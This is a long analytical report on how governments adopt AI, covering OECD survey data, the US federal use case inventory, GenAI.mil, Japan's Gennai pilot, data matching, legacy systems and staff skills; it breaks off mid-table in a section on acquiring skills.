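The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, surveys its members about digital government. The latest results, in the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), cover 36 countries because Germany and the United States did not take part.

| Area of government | Countries using AI, 2023 survey | Countries using AI, 2025 survey |
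|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | not measured | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| At least one of the four | not given | 35 of 36 (97%) |

The two columns cover slightly different groups, since Greece, the Slovak Republic and Switzerland have figures only in the later survey. This hardly matters for internal processes, because even if all three use AI there, so do 28 of the original 33 countries, up from 23. For policymaking, excluding those three countries leaves between 10 and 13 of the original 33, compared with 11 before, so the number may not have grown.

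The OECD thinks governments find it easier to apply AI to structured administrative tasks, such as classifying documents, than to policymaking, where judgments are easier to dispute and data is harder to assemble. Its figures on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, fit that explanation. The most common use, found in 20 of the 36 countries, was helping public servants with drafting, searching and similar work.

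The 97 percent figure reveals almost nothing about scale, because it counts whole countries, and a country needs AI in only one area to qualify. If a country's benefits office were its only public body with any AI, and used it only to sort letters, the country would still be among the 35. Seven countries, including Estonia, France and Korea, use AI in all four areas, but each area could still contain a single small tool. The figure also has little room to register progress. If every government in the OECD moved from pilots to full production next year, it would rise by 3 points at most.

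The data are also older than their labels suggest. The OECD published the results in 2026 and dates them to 2025, but they cover the period from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024. Because they end about half a year before KPMG's survey, they can't show whether its forecast is coming true. They do help explain KPMG's starting point. By the end of 2024 nearly every OECD government had some AI, yet in 2025 only 9 percent of KPMG's government respondents placed their organizations at the top stage.

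Trials account for much of the gap between those two figures. The OECD describes "a proliferation of pilots with little potential to scale" and attributes it partly to governments' difficulty in measuring what AI achieves. An earlier OECD study, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examined 200 use cases in 11 functions of government, from tax administration to the courts. It found that governments often introduced AI tools piecemeal, with no overall body to steer the work or pass on lessons, and that this limited the potential for scaling.

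Those 200 cases cannot show what percentage of projects stay pilots. The OECD found them through desk research, discussions with officials and its own data collections, and it warns that the findings do not generalize to all government AI. Projects that people wanted to talk about were more likely to be included. The sample may also miss some of the most established AI. Officials in an OECD working party suggested that governments don't think to report older, narrower systems because people no longer see them as AI. A tax office that has long used machine learning to pick returns for audit, for example, might well leave it out.

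### The US inventory

The US federal government publishes an inventory of the AI use cases that its agencies report. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released the combined inventory for 2025 on 14 April 2026. It contains 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). In *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the think tank Brookings counted only 41 agencies with use cases. The other 15 may have reported that they had none.

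Many of the 3,611 use cases are not in use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to list use cases at every stage: pre-deployment (in development or acquisition), pilot, deployed and retired. Global Government Forum reports that 1,818 were deployed or piloted, about half the total. Madison Alder reported in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that another 9 percent, or roughly 325, had been retired. That leaves nearly 1,500 that agencies were still developing or buying, or for which they gave no stage.

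The figure of 1,818 still includes both routine use and trials. Where agencies stated a stage, Brookings found nearly 60 percent of use cases in pilot or pre-deployment. If the same share holds for the entries without a stage, between 1,100 and 1,400 use cases were deployed. That would mean between three and four in ten entries on the list were in production, which is the kind of use relevant to KPMG's question. The range is wide because it is unclear whether Brookings counted retired use cases when it calculated the share.

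Global Government Forum and GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* both report that the Department of Health and Human Services has 447 "active" use cases, the most of any agency. That number appears to be the department's whole inventory, including retired and planned uses. Brookings reports that the department's 89 health and medical use cases make up 20 percent of its inventory, which implies a total of about 445.

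An agency can also report many use cases without depending on AI. NASA reported 425, the second most in the government, but its spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that most of its AI systems were still in research or discovery phases, partly because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight. Small agencies reported an average of five use cases each, and one of them could easily rely on AI more than NASA does.

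The inventory also exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and other agencies need not report national security uses. Brookings notes that it does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, OMB also introduced a separate category for widely used commercial AI tools that year so that agencies could concentrate on describing their more specialized uses. The total of 3,611 may therefore leave out chatbots that many officials use every day.

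For those chatbots, the best available figure measures access. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three-quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported giving at least one major AI chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. The biggest agencies could reach that threshold with a small share of their staff, since 10,000 people would be 5 percent of a department with 200,000 employees.

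### Growth of 105 percent or 69 percent

Journalists and researchers gave very different growth rates for the same inventory because they started from different 2024 totals. Werner (2024) reported in *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* that OMB's first list, released that December, had 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* describes that list as current on 16 December. By 23 January 2025, OMB's online *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had grown to 2,133 use cases from 41 agencies.

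| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first list for 2024 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| With the updated list for 2024 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| With the updated list, NASA left out of both years | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

GovExec and Global Government Forum used the first list, and Brookings used the updated one. The updated list is the better base because it is more complete. The 2024 total rose by 21 percent in the about five weeks between the two versions, and counting those additions as growth during 2025 would be a mistake.

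Even the 69 percent overstates how much more AI agencies were using. NASA's entries jumped from 18 to 425, which Dooren attributed to new reporting requirements and feedback on the previous year's list rather than a major change in the agency's work. NASA now included previously unreported research and development uses. Without NASA, growth falls to 51 percent. The Department of Energy's entries also rose, from 79 to 340. FedScoop does not explain that rise, but when the department's list jumped in 2023, the department cited a clarification of what counted as research and development.

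Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the overall increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA." The separate category for commercial tools may have held the total down, so the size of the real growth is unknown. It was probably substantial, though, since 26 agencies reported more use cases than the year before.

Errors in the entries are harder to correct for. Agencies fill in the inventory themselves, and Brookings found that some offices were unsure what to report and in how much detail. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, audited earlier inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

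Some agencies don't give each use case a permanent identifier, which is the most damaging gap for checking a forecast. To see how often pilots become routine, a researcher would look up the stage of every pilot on the 2024 list a year later. But Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 use cases across the two years by agency and name, about half of the 2024 list. If the benefits office listed "mail triage pilot" one year and "automated correspondence routing" the next, the match would fail, and a pilot that had become routine would look like one abandoned project and one new one.

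### GenAI.mil: three million people with access

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, has given AI to more people than most governments employ. Its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). That day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed staff that the tool was on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors, according to Joint Base San Antonio's website. A count of people with access would therefore show the rollout as complete on its first day.

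The number of users took longer to rise, though it rose fast. According to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, more than a million people had used the platform within two months. Fortune (2026) reported that the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million by the end of August 2026, when it announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok.

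These totals include everyone who has ever used the platform, but officials have not always described them that way. On 12 June, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said 1.5 million of 3.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Two weeks later, CDAO (2026) wrote that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" GenAI.mil. If both statements were correct, nearly everyone who had ever used the tool would have been using it daily, which is rare for software.

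James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave a more believable account in September. He estimated that about half a million of the 1.7 million users were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Those power users make up 17 percent of the workforce, compared with 57 percent who had ever used the platform and roughly 100 percent who had access to it.

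One day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total for the nine months since the platform's launch. The total should be at least as large as the figure for any one week. Mazol may have repeated the total from August, after which use could have jumped, or the two officials may have meant different things by "user". Until the department publishes its definitions, the half million is the safer number for regular use, though that was one official's estimate at a conference.

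Half a million regular users would still be a large increase from the about 80,000 people in the department who, Mazol and Michael both said, used generative AI before the launch. This is the strongest evidence so far that a government can spread a tool through its workforce in less than a year, as KPMG's respondents expected to do.

Use cases are harder to count, because the department is exempt from the federal inventory. Its staff had built more than 100,000 AI agents on the platform by April and "hundreds of thousands" by late June, but an agent is not necessarily a use case in production. A captain might build one to reformat her weekly report and never open it again. Michael said the department was starting with simpler use cases, such as job descriptions and first drafts of reports to Congress. The department could measure the share of cases handled by counting how many of its reports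 to Congress begin as AI drafts, but neither the launch notices nor the officials' remarks include a figure of that kind.

### Gennai: a pilot for 180,000 officials

Japan's national government has moved more gradually and still calls its rollout a pilot. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's shared technology, first built a generative AI service called Gennai for its own employees. On 29 May 2026 it opened the service to about 100,000 staff across the ministries, and it aims to reach around 180,000, according to its *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for "Government AI GENAI"*. That target is about 62 percent of the roughly 290,000 national civil servants in the general service, by Digital Today's count. Full use is due to start only in fiscal year 2027, which begins that April, according to *公共機関における状況*, part of a white paper from Japan's communications ministry.

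Japanese officials already use Gennai for real work, including drafting the answers ministers give in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Matsumoto, the disaster minister, told the Diet that staff draft an answer with Gennai and check the facts, and the minister then reviews and approves it. A chief information officer in Tokyo who received KPMG's survey could honestly have described such a system as either a pilot or in production.

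In August and September, 6,439 officials answered the Digital Agency's first survey on Gennai, according to *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足* (日本時事新聞, 2026). AiSeek's summary of the survey, *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), reports that 31.2 percent of them said they hardly ever or never used it. The other 69 percent used it at least sometimes. The share of users among all staff with access is probably lower, because people who never open a tool have little reason to answer questions about it.

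Reports of this survey disagree about the base for its headline result, that 71.7 percent were satisfied with Gennai. 日本時事新聞 gives this as a share of people who use Gennai at least once a week, and AiSeek as a share of all respondents. The first version is more plausible because only 69 percent of respondents used Gennai more than rarely, so the second would require some people who hardly used it to be satisfied with it.

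"Weekly use" can also include very light use. In figures on its own staff, the Digital Agency (2025) counted anyone who had run the AI at least once that week as a user, so an official who asked one question counted the same as one who drafted with Gennai all day.

Before the wider rollout, Japan's ministries had been buying or building their own systems. At the end of 2025, all 25 ministries and agencies were using generative AI, but only 18 had opened it to their whole organization, up from 17 three months earlier. The Digital Agency gives these numbers in *令和７年度第３回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), a summary of reports that every ministry must file regularly. For each system, the ministry reports whether it is in trial or routine use, who uses it and whether there is a target for results. If ministries also reported the number of regular users and the share of work handled, reports like these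 would contain almost everything needed to test a forecast like KPMG's.

Japan also has no figure for the share of work AI handles. When asked how much AI contributed to answers in the Diet, Matsumoto said it was difficult to express in numbers. That is a fair reply about a single answer, which combines a draft, a correction and the minister's own phrasing. A ministry could still count the answers that started as Gennai drafts, which would give a cruder but usable number.

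### Services in which AI handles the cases

Some governments publish figures for the cases their AI handles. According to the OECD, Askur, a chatbot on Iceland's central government website, addresses 90 percent of the correspondence from citizens. By this measure, Askur is far ahead of GenAI.mil and Gennai, but Iceland has fewer inhabitants than the US Defense Department has regular AI users.

The 90 percent figure also needs a definition. If Askur replies to 90 percent of messages and every reply settles the matter, staff handle only the remaining 10 percent. But if half of the people who get a reply write back and ask for a human, staff handle more than half of all inquiries. The OECD says that calls and emails to service centers fell significantly, which suggests that many of the replies were good enough.

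Brazil's Alice system checks public purchases for signs of fraud, errors and waste. In 2023 it analyzed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, about one for every 940 purchases. A system like this can cover a large part of a service even if very few employees open it, so a count of staff with access would miss it almost entirely. An inventory like the American one would list it as a single entry, the same as a tool that rewrites staff notices.

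The US Social Security Administration, the closest real counterpart to the benefits office, listed 17 AI use cases that support service delivery and benefits processing in 2025, according to Brookings. To judge whether the agency has AI at scale, we would also need to know how many of its claims pass through any of them.

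## Preparing data and old systems

An AI system can handle a claim only if it can read the records the claim depends on. Pilots tend to make this look easier than it is, because somebody prepares the records in advance.

Suppose the benefits office wants software that checks new claims for missing information. For the pilot, an analyst exports 5,000 old claims and adds each claimant's address, earnings and medical certificates. She deletes duplicates, corrects misspelled names and drops about 300 claims because she can't find all their records. The software does well on the rest, so the office decides to use it for everyone.

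In production, the tool has to use records that nobody has cleaned first. Addresses come from the population register, earnings from the tax office and certificates from the health service. Each body has its own way of numbering people and its own schedule for updating records. "Income" may mean last year's total to the tax office and this month's pay to the benefits office. The health service may have agreed to hand over certificates once, for a trial, which doesn't entitle the benefits office to request new ones every day. If the housing department later wants to copy the tool, it will face the same problems with different records.

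### How well governments manage their data

In KPMG's survey, 37 percent of government respondents claimed high maturity in managing data, but others may manage it well too. KPMG offered five levels of maturity, and for cybersecurity it counted only the top level, continuous improvement, as mature. If it did the same for data, some of the other respondents already document and monitor how they handle it.

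A third of respondents were still designing their data and analytics strategy or said that funding was limiting it. KPMG's answer option about funding also mentions a lack of executive support, so money may not be the only constraint.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents expected a larger budget for data and analytics, and many of them expected a rise of more than 10 percent. The increase could buy less than those figures suggest, because 40 percent of respondents would spend more than 40 percent of their technology budget on maintenance. Suppose the benefits office has a technology budget of US$20 million and spends US$9 million of it on maintenance and US$1 million on data. A 10 percent rise in the data budget would add US$100,000, but a 2 percent rise in maintenance costs would take away US$180,000.

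KPMG's survey gives only weak support to its expectation that many governments will spend the coming year connecting their data. When asked which improvement to data mattered most for the next 12 months, 10 percent of respondents chose interoperability, the same share as an even split among the ten options. Data security came first with 14 percent, and audits of data integrity and ownership came last with 8 percent. With 115 respondents, these differences are too small to show a clear priority.

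The OECD asked governments what rules and systems they have, which is easier to verify than maturity. The table shows some of the results from *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026), a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook*.

| What the country has | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| A data strategy for the public sector | 34 |
| Standards for describing datasets | 33 |
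| Guidance on sharing data within the public sector | 30 |
| A government-wide system for exchanging data | 30 |
| Standards for data inventories | 28 |
| Standards for assessing data quality | 23 |
| An exchange system that more than half of central government bodies use | 23 |

Nearly all the countries have a strategy, but more than a third have no common way to assess the quality of their data. A country with a strategy but no quality standard could still have the benefits office's problem, because the tax office would not have to check how many of its addresses are out of date.

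The OECD defines its 63 percent figure for the use of exchange systems in two conflicting ways. In its summary, it reports that on average 63 percent of public institutions are connected to their national system, and Biometric Update's *OECD urges mandatory use of shared infrastructure to scale DPI adoption* repeats this. Later in the chapter, 63 percent is the share of countries (23 of 36) where more than half of central bodies use the system. The second version is safer because the OECD gives the count behind it.

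Computing power seems to be less of an obstacle. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 26 of the 36 countries it covers have cloud computing capacity for AI. The OECD is more concerned about immature data governance and the lack of high-quality training data. It also finds that AI is more likely to scale in tax administration and financial management, where governments have long collected data in a regular form, than in the design and delivery of services.

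### Old systems in the United Kingdom

The best figures on legacy systems come from the UK. Most other governments have not analysed their legacy systems, according to the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, so the UK's may be no worse than those elsewhere.

The UK's technology department estimated that 28 percent of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024. The OECD adds that the share reaches 70 percent in some organizations.

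*Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, concluded that old technology and poor data were putting AI adoption at risk. The government had promised a repair plan for each of its 72 highest-risk systems, but 21 still had no repair funding. Officials admitted that departments had too often moved repair money to other purposes.

The committee drew on a survey of 87 government bodies by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the UK government. In the NAO's March 2024 report, 62 percent of these bodies named access to good-quality data as a barrier to AI. Seventy percent were piloting or planning AI, and 37 percent had deployed it. These figures are consistent with data holding pilots back, but they don't prove it, because the NAO asked for opinions and did not trace why particular pilots stalled. More bodies, 70 percent, named difficulty recruiting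 and keeping people with AI skills as a barrier.

Reports from 2026 suggest that the problem has persisted. In March, the Public Accounts Committee called the use of data analytics against fraud and error "underdeveloped", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). The government loses an estimated £55 billion to £81 billion a year to fraud and error, mostly through tax and welfare. Public Finance's *PAC urges beefed up data analytics capability to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the committee blamed fragmented data and inadequate digital leadership. In June, the NAO warned that outdated systems and poor data were also hampering financial management across government, according to Public Finance's *Legacy systems and data issues undermining financial management* (2026).

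The same month, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed legacy systems and hype among four barriers to digital government. Its example of hype was the claim that digitization could save £45 billion a year. The OECD had repeated that figure as the cost of old technology, and the committee's criticism is a reason to treat it with caution.

In its response, the government promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on modernizing old systems. It also said its financial systems could not produce yearly figures for each department's digital spending, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Without these figures, Parliament will find it hard to check whether money meant for repairs is again being spent elsewhere.

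### Listing the data and finding its owners

To prepare data, the team first lists the facts that each of the software's decisions will depend on, where they come from and how recent they must be. Letter sorting needs little more than the letters and a list of desks. Claim checking needs addresses, earnings and certificates, and the earnings must be no more than a month old.

An organization can make a short list of the data for one use case or an inventory of everything it has. The short list takes days or weeks, and the team can start right away. A full inventory takes much longer but helps every later project, and it can reveal that two departments collect the same information. Starting with the short list usually makes sense, in a format that can grow into an inventory. The list has failed if a column in the pilot data has no source because the analyst typed it in herself, since that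 column will be empty in production.

Each source then needs an owner, a named person who answers for its quality. The owner could work for the body that collects the data or for a central data office. The tax office, for example, knows why its earnings records contain errors and can correct them at the source, while a central office is better placed to settle disputes between departments. A sensible division is for the collecting body to own the content and the central office to set common rules. If an error that the benefits office has corrected comes back with the next update, the office fixed only a copy, and the original still needs correcting.

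Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, found that data problems were a main cause of failed AI projects. They also noted that people often see tasks such as cleaning data as low-prestige work. A manager who wants this work done may have to put it in somebody's job description.

### Agreeing on identifiers and definitions

To combine records from several bodies, the office has to know which belong to the same person. UK public services use different identifiers, largely because of old data and systems, according to the NAO's *Managing digital identity*.

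One solution is to give each person one number that every public body uses. This makes matching simple and accurate, but it usually requires a law, and it also helps an official or a thief assemble a full picture of someone's life. The alternative is to match people by name, date of birth and address. That works with existing records, but it fails when people move, marry or have names that clerks spell in several ways.

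Definitions need the same attention. The benefits office and the tax office could adopt one meaning of "income", which would remove the mismatch but might require changing the law and both systems. Or they could keep their own meanings and agree on a rule for converting one into the other. Conversion is quicker, though no rule can recover this month's pay from a yearly total. A common sign of failure is that two bodies get very different totals when they count the same group, such as single parents with earnings.

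Even a good match rate can leave many people with incomplete files. Suppose the benefits office serves one million people and links its own records to the population register, the tax office and the health service. Each link finds the right record for 98 percent of people. If the links fail independently, so that a failure at one makes a failure at another no more or less likely, the number of people with a complete file is

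1,000,000 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 941,192

The other 58,808 people, or about 59,000, lack at least one record. The number grows quickly as the office adds links.

| Links, each matching 98 percent | People with an incomplete file |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 |
| 3 | about 59,000 |
| 5 | about 96,000 |
| 10 | about 183,000 |

In practice, the links are unlikely to fail independently. For example, a woman whose name has three spellings may go unmatched in all three sources. If the same people failed to match every time, only 20,000 would have incomplete files, but those files would lack data from all three sources. If nobody failed to match more than once, 60,000 people would have incomplete files. To keep that number below 10,000 with three independent links, each link would have to match about 99.7 percent of people.

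In the pilot, the same match rates would leave about 294 of the 5,000 claims incomplete, close to the 300 the analyst dropped. Repairing them at ten minutes each would have taken her about 49 hours. At that speed, repairing 59,000 files would take roughly 9,800 hours, or a year's work for six people. The full service would therefore need a budget for manual repairs, even though the pilot could succeed with them.

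A link can also attach the wrong record. If one match in a thousand joined two different people, almost 3,000 claimants would have somebody else's address, earnings or certificates in their files. These errors are harder to detect because the files look complete. An office that measures only the share of records matched might add to these errors, because looser matching rules raise that share but also produce more wrong matches.

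How an AI system handles an incomplete file depends on how its developers treat missing information. It may treat a missing earnings record as zero earnings, so that the office pays too much. It may take a missing certificate as proof that the claimant never sent one, and recommend refusal. If it estimates missing values from similar claimants, it may be accurate on average but wrong about a particular person. An AI agent could also send a fluent letter explaining the mistaken decision.

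The office should therefore record "no record found" separately from "the record shows zero". When a record is missing, the software could ask the claimant for a document or pass the file to a clerk, but it should not refuse a claim or stop a payment for that reason alone. The office would need enough clerks to handle these files. The NAO found that staffing problems contributed to errors in the UK tax department's crackdown on Child Benefit fraud, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

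### Settling the legal basis

A public body that holds useful data may not be allowed to share it, or may not know whether it can. The OECD found rules that forbid sharing, rules that officials find unclear, and approvals that take months. Less often, governments had signed contracts that gave companies the rights to reuse the data.

Governments can permit a particular kind of data sharing by law, or they can let public bodies make separate agreements. A law takes longer, but it can cover every benefits office in the country and give claimants a clear rule to rely on. An agreement between two willing bodies may be ready in weeks, but a pilot that depends on one can't spread until each new body has negotiated its own. If 20 local offices each need data from three sources, they could end up with 60 agreements.

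People disagree about how cautious governments should be in sharing data. The think tank Reform argued in evidence to the Public Accounts Committee that the UK government was too risk-averse. Suresh Renukappa and colleagues stressed public concern about giving sensitive data to private companies to develop AI tools, and said citizens should know how their data is used. In an OECD survey, only about 52 percent of people were confident that public institutions use their personal data solely for legitimate purposes. Both concerns are reasonable, and letting an office get only the facts it needs can address some of each. For example, the benefits office may need to know only whether a claimant earned less than the limit last month. The tax office can answer yes or no without sharing the full record.

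Involving lawyers only after the pilot is too late, because the permission for the pilot may cover research on old claims but not decisions about new ones.

### Building the connection

Once it has permission, the office can copy the records into one central store or use an exchange to request them from separate registers as needed. A central store suits work that compares many people at once, such as training a model to detect unusual claims, and it keeps running when another body's system is down. But the copies go out of date, and a single break-in could expose everything. An exchange leaves each record with its owner and sends only the data requested. The answer is as current as the register, though the service slows down or stops if one register does. An exchange is usually better for checking individual claims.

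Italy's National Digital Data Platform connects over 9,000 entities, including central and local government bodies, universities and private organizations. An institution uses a shared catalogue to publish an interface, a fixed format in which other software can request its data. It then issues digital tokens that authorize others to use the interface and leave a traceable record of each exchange. According to the OECD, people get forms with their details already filled in, and public bodies can check eligibility for benefits automatically. The number of connected entities doesn't show how much data they exchange, but the design provides what the benefits office needs, including a record of who requested what.

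Japan has a similar network for records tied to its personal identification numbers. It passes data between public bodies without storing any itself, so there is no central copy to steal. Sweden's Agency for Digital Government leads Ena, a national framework that gives public bodies common components for secure data exchange.

Biometric Update reports that the OECD cites Estonia's X-tee and Finland's Suomi.fi data exchanges as evidence that governments should require public bodies to use shared systems, along with strong data protection. The argument for compulsion is that an exchange is of little use until most bodies have joined, and the first to join bear the cost before they see much benefit. Some may also resist because easier sharing could reduce their role. But a strict deadline can force a small agency with an old system to spend its repair money on connecting.

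An exchange still has to connect to the old systems behind it. The benefits office could replace its payments database from the 1990s or build an interface in front of it. The interface might take months and doesn't disrupt daily payments, but the office would then have to maintain both. Replacement may take years and could interrupt payments if it goes wrong, but it removes the old system's running costs, which the UK government puts at up to three or four times those of a modern one. AI may make replacement easier, and the US Defense Department has already used it to modernize old code.

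If the old database can answer requests fast enough, an interface is a reasonable first step. The office should test this with realistic volumes, since a database built for a few hundred clerks may be too slow when an AI agent sends thousands of requests an hour. If clerks are retyping data from one screen into another, that is a sign the connection has failed, even if the project plan lists it as complete.

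### Monitoring quality after launch

Data that was good at launch can get worse even if the AI doesn't change. For example, the tax office might rename a field, or the health service might merge two regional databases and create duplicates.

Automatic checks can test every record for missing values, impossible dates and sudden changes in the match rate. They cost little to run but can't detect a plausible but incorrect address. To find such errors, a clerk has to compare a sample of files with the original documents or contact the claimants. This is slow, so the office might check 200 files a month, including extra cases from groups whose records often fail to match, such as people who have recently moved. Together, the checks should reveal problems before claimants complain.

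The office should also decide before launch how bad the data can get before the software has to stop. Suppose the tax office changes its format and the match rate for earnings falls from 98 to 95 percent, while the other two links stay the same. The number of people with incomplete files would rise from about 59,000 to about 88,000. An alarm set at 97 percent would go off on the first day, and clerks could take over the affected claims until the tax office fixed the link.

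## Finding the skills, inside or from suppliers

Governments need skilled people to connect registers, repair files and decide when the software has to stop. By KPMG's figures, they are less short of them than other organizations. In KPMG's government edition, 38 percent of respondents said they had great ideas for digital transformation over the next two years but lacked the talent to carry them out, compared with 53 percent across all industries in its main report. In KPMG's 2024 survey, 66 percent of government respondents reported a similar shortage.

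Other evidence suggests the shortage is still serious. The OECD calls skills gaps the most common challenge for AI in government, and UK public bodies surveyed by the National Audit Office named AI skills as a barrier more often than data. KPMG's respondents ranked skills and talent as the most important factor in delivering their technology strategy.

### Why only 38 percent reported a shortage

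The drop from 66 to 38 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. It is 28 percentage points, and the margin of error on the difference between two random samples of 118 and 115 people would be about 12 points.

Governments may really have become better at finding talent, or may need less of it. In 2024, 68 percent of government respondents told KPMG that AI was helping them fill skill gaps among knowledge workers, and the tools have improved greatly since. An analyst who once needed a programmer to merge two lists can now ask a chatbot for the code. But at least a third of the 2024 respondents must have said both that AI was helping to fill gaps and that they lacked talent, so the help wasn't enough for everyone.

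The sample may also have changed. A quarter of the 2024 respondents worked for organizations with no more than 1,000 employees, while KPMG describes the organizations in the 2026 edition as having revenues above US$1 billion. Large organizations can usually hire specialists more easily. But even if every small organization in 2024 reported a shortage, about 55 percent of the larger ones must have reported one too, so leaving out the small organizations could explain at most 11 of the 28 points. A different mix of countries could explain more, but KPMG hasn't published which countries were included.

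Another possibility is that governments' plans have become more modest. A benefits office that only wants to move its payments database to newer servers can probably manage with the staff it has. The survey item also combines two statements, that an organization has great ideas and that it lacks the talent to carry them out, so an office with no ambitious ideas should disagree with it even if it has no programmers.

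Alternatively, skill shortages may still lie ahead for governments. KPMG warns that skill gaps an organization could manage during pilots become riskier at full scale. Fewer government bodies than companies had reached the top adoption stage, which could explain why governments report fewer shortages than companies do. It's a weaker explanation for the fall in reported shortages since 2024, when governments probably had even less AI in routine use.

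The published figures don't show which explanation is right. I would not conclude from the 38 percent that the other 62 percent have the people they need, because many of them may not have tried any work that would reveal a shortage.

### Five kinds of work

"Talent" is too broad a category for planning, because putting AI into routine use takes at least five kinds of work, and people who are good at one may be no good at another.

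| Work | What it requires | Who does it in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool well | Knowing where it tends to fail, and checking what it produces | Most of the 2,000 staff |
| Redesigning a service | Knowing the rules and the claimants, and having the authority to drop a step | A few experienced officers and their managers |
| Building and running systems | Programming, connecting data, testing, fixing faults | A small technical team |
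| Buying systems | Describing what the system must do, testing suppliers' claims, negotiating | A buyer, a lawyer and an engineer |
| Supervising AI agents | Knowing the work well enough to notice a wrong decision, and being able to stop the agent | Experienced claims officers |

A course on writing prompts might help all 2,000 people draft better notices, but it won't teach anyone to connect the payments database to the tax office. Hiring two excellent engineers won't help much either if no manager is willing to change how the office handles claims.

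Poor tools can also be mistaken for poor skills. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US defense official said that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a private AI subscription. The official complained that GenAI.mil wasn't connected to other software or to an inbox, which training wouldn't fix. Another official had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to force them to learn. That will get people using the tool, but it doesn't teach them when to distrust it.

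### What governments teach

Most governments offer some training. The table shows how many of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey reported programs on each topic in 2023 and 2024.

| Training topic | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Any AI skills | 32 |
| Practical use of AI tools | 28 |
| Ethical use of AI tools | 22 |
| Data privacy and security | 20 |
| Using AI in public services | 13 |
| Using AI in policymaking | 13 |

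Governments mostly teach people to use a tool, which is the easiest of the five kinds of work to cover in a general course. Only 13 countries train staff to use AI in public services, which is the training the benefits office would need most, and a country needs just one short online course to be counted among them.

Several countries have started programs since then. Brazil's training portal has separate courses for five groups, from frontline staff to senior leaders. Colombia offers public servants a free 80-hour diploma. The UK's "AI for All" program is for its whole civil service.

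The OECD describes what these programs teach but gives no results, such as whether people who took a course made fewer mistakes. The benefits office could test this fairly cheaply by training half of its teams in spring and the rest in autumn, choosing at random who goes first. In summer, everyone would check the same 20 AI-drafted letters, five of them with a wrong date or amount. If the trained teams found no more errors than the others, the office should change the course before paying for the autumn round.

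### Hiring only when AI can't do the job

More than a third of government respondents told KPMG that they hire for a role only if they can confirm that AI can't do its tasks. This rule could leave them without people who can manage AI agents, a skill that 86 percent expect to become important.

Claims officers learn to spot a suspicious payslip by handling thousands of ordinary claims. Those are also the first claims an AI agent can take over, so the rule mostly blocks the junior jobs where people gain this experience.

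Suppose the benefits office has 60 claims officers, six leave every year, and a trainee needs three years to learn to judge claims competently. The office stops hiring because agents can do the routine work, and it calculates that 30 officers will be enough to supervise them. It reaches 30 after five years and falls to 24 a year later. To prevent the drop to 24, it would have to take on six trainees at the end of the third year. It would still have 42 officers then, 12 more than it thinks it needs, so the rule would forbid the hiring.

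The rule saves money that could pay for engineers, and more than three-quarters of respondents say they already recruit for AI roles such as prompt engineers and AI ethicists. Agents may also get good enough to need much less supervision. But if an office relies on that and the agents don't improve enough, it will need three years to recover. The office could keep the rule but exempt a fixed number of trainee posts, and have those trainees decide some claims without AI as part of their training.

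### Train, hire, share or buy

A public body can get skills in four ways. The entries in the table are typical and will vary by country and labor market.

| Way | Cost | Speed | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train existing staff | Low per person, mostly working time | Days for using a tool, a year or more for building one | Low, unless the trained people leave |
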